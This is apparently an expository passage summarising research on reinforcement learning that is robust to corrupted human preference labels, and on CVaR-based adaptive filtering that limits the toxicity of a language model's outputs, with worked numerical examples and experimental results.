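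### Human feedback and language models

In some problems the learner sees no rewards, only people's judgements about which of two episodes is better. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study the case where an adversary flips up to C of these judgements over K episodes. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features, where a false label would do the most damage. When transitions are known, its regret bound for CVaR at level τ has two main terms, an ordinary one that grows as √(K/τ) and one from corruption that grows as C/τ. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the first by about 4.5 and the second by 20, because CVaR can give an error in the tail up to 1/τ times its usual weight.

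Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, use CVaR to limit the toxicity of a language model's responses without changing the model. A classifier scores several candidate responses to each prompt, and a filter rejects those that score above a threshold. If it rejects them all, the model gives no answer and the loss L is zero. Otherwise, L is the true toxicity of the most toxic accepted response, on a scale from 0 to 1.

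After each prompt, the method calculates c + (L − c)⁺/τ, where L is the response's loss and c is a running estimate of the loss quantile. It lowers the threshold if the result is above the target and raises it if below. With τ = 0.15, a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and c = 0.05, a response with toxicity 0.5 lowers the threshold by about 0.15. A harmless response raises it by 0.0025, so it takes 59 harmless responses to offset the toxic one if c stays the same.

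Chen and colleagues prove that after T prompts, the CVaR of the whole sequence of losses exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the prompts. For these settings, this bound is about 0.16 after 10,000 prompts and 0.015 after a million.

In experiments with Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, CVaR stayed much closer to the target than the proof guarantees, whether the mix of responses was stable, grew steadily more toxic or changed erratically. A fixed threshold, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, kept toxicity far below the target by rejecting many more responses than necessary. A second classifier, rather than people, provided the "true" toxicity scores. In real use, a person or system would have to score responses reliably after the model gives them, because the threshold can be adjusted only in response to detected harm.
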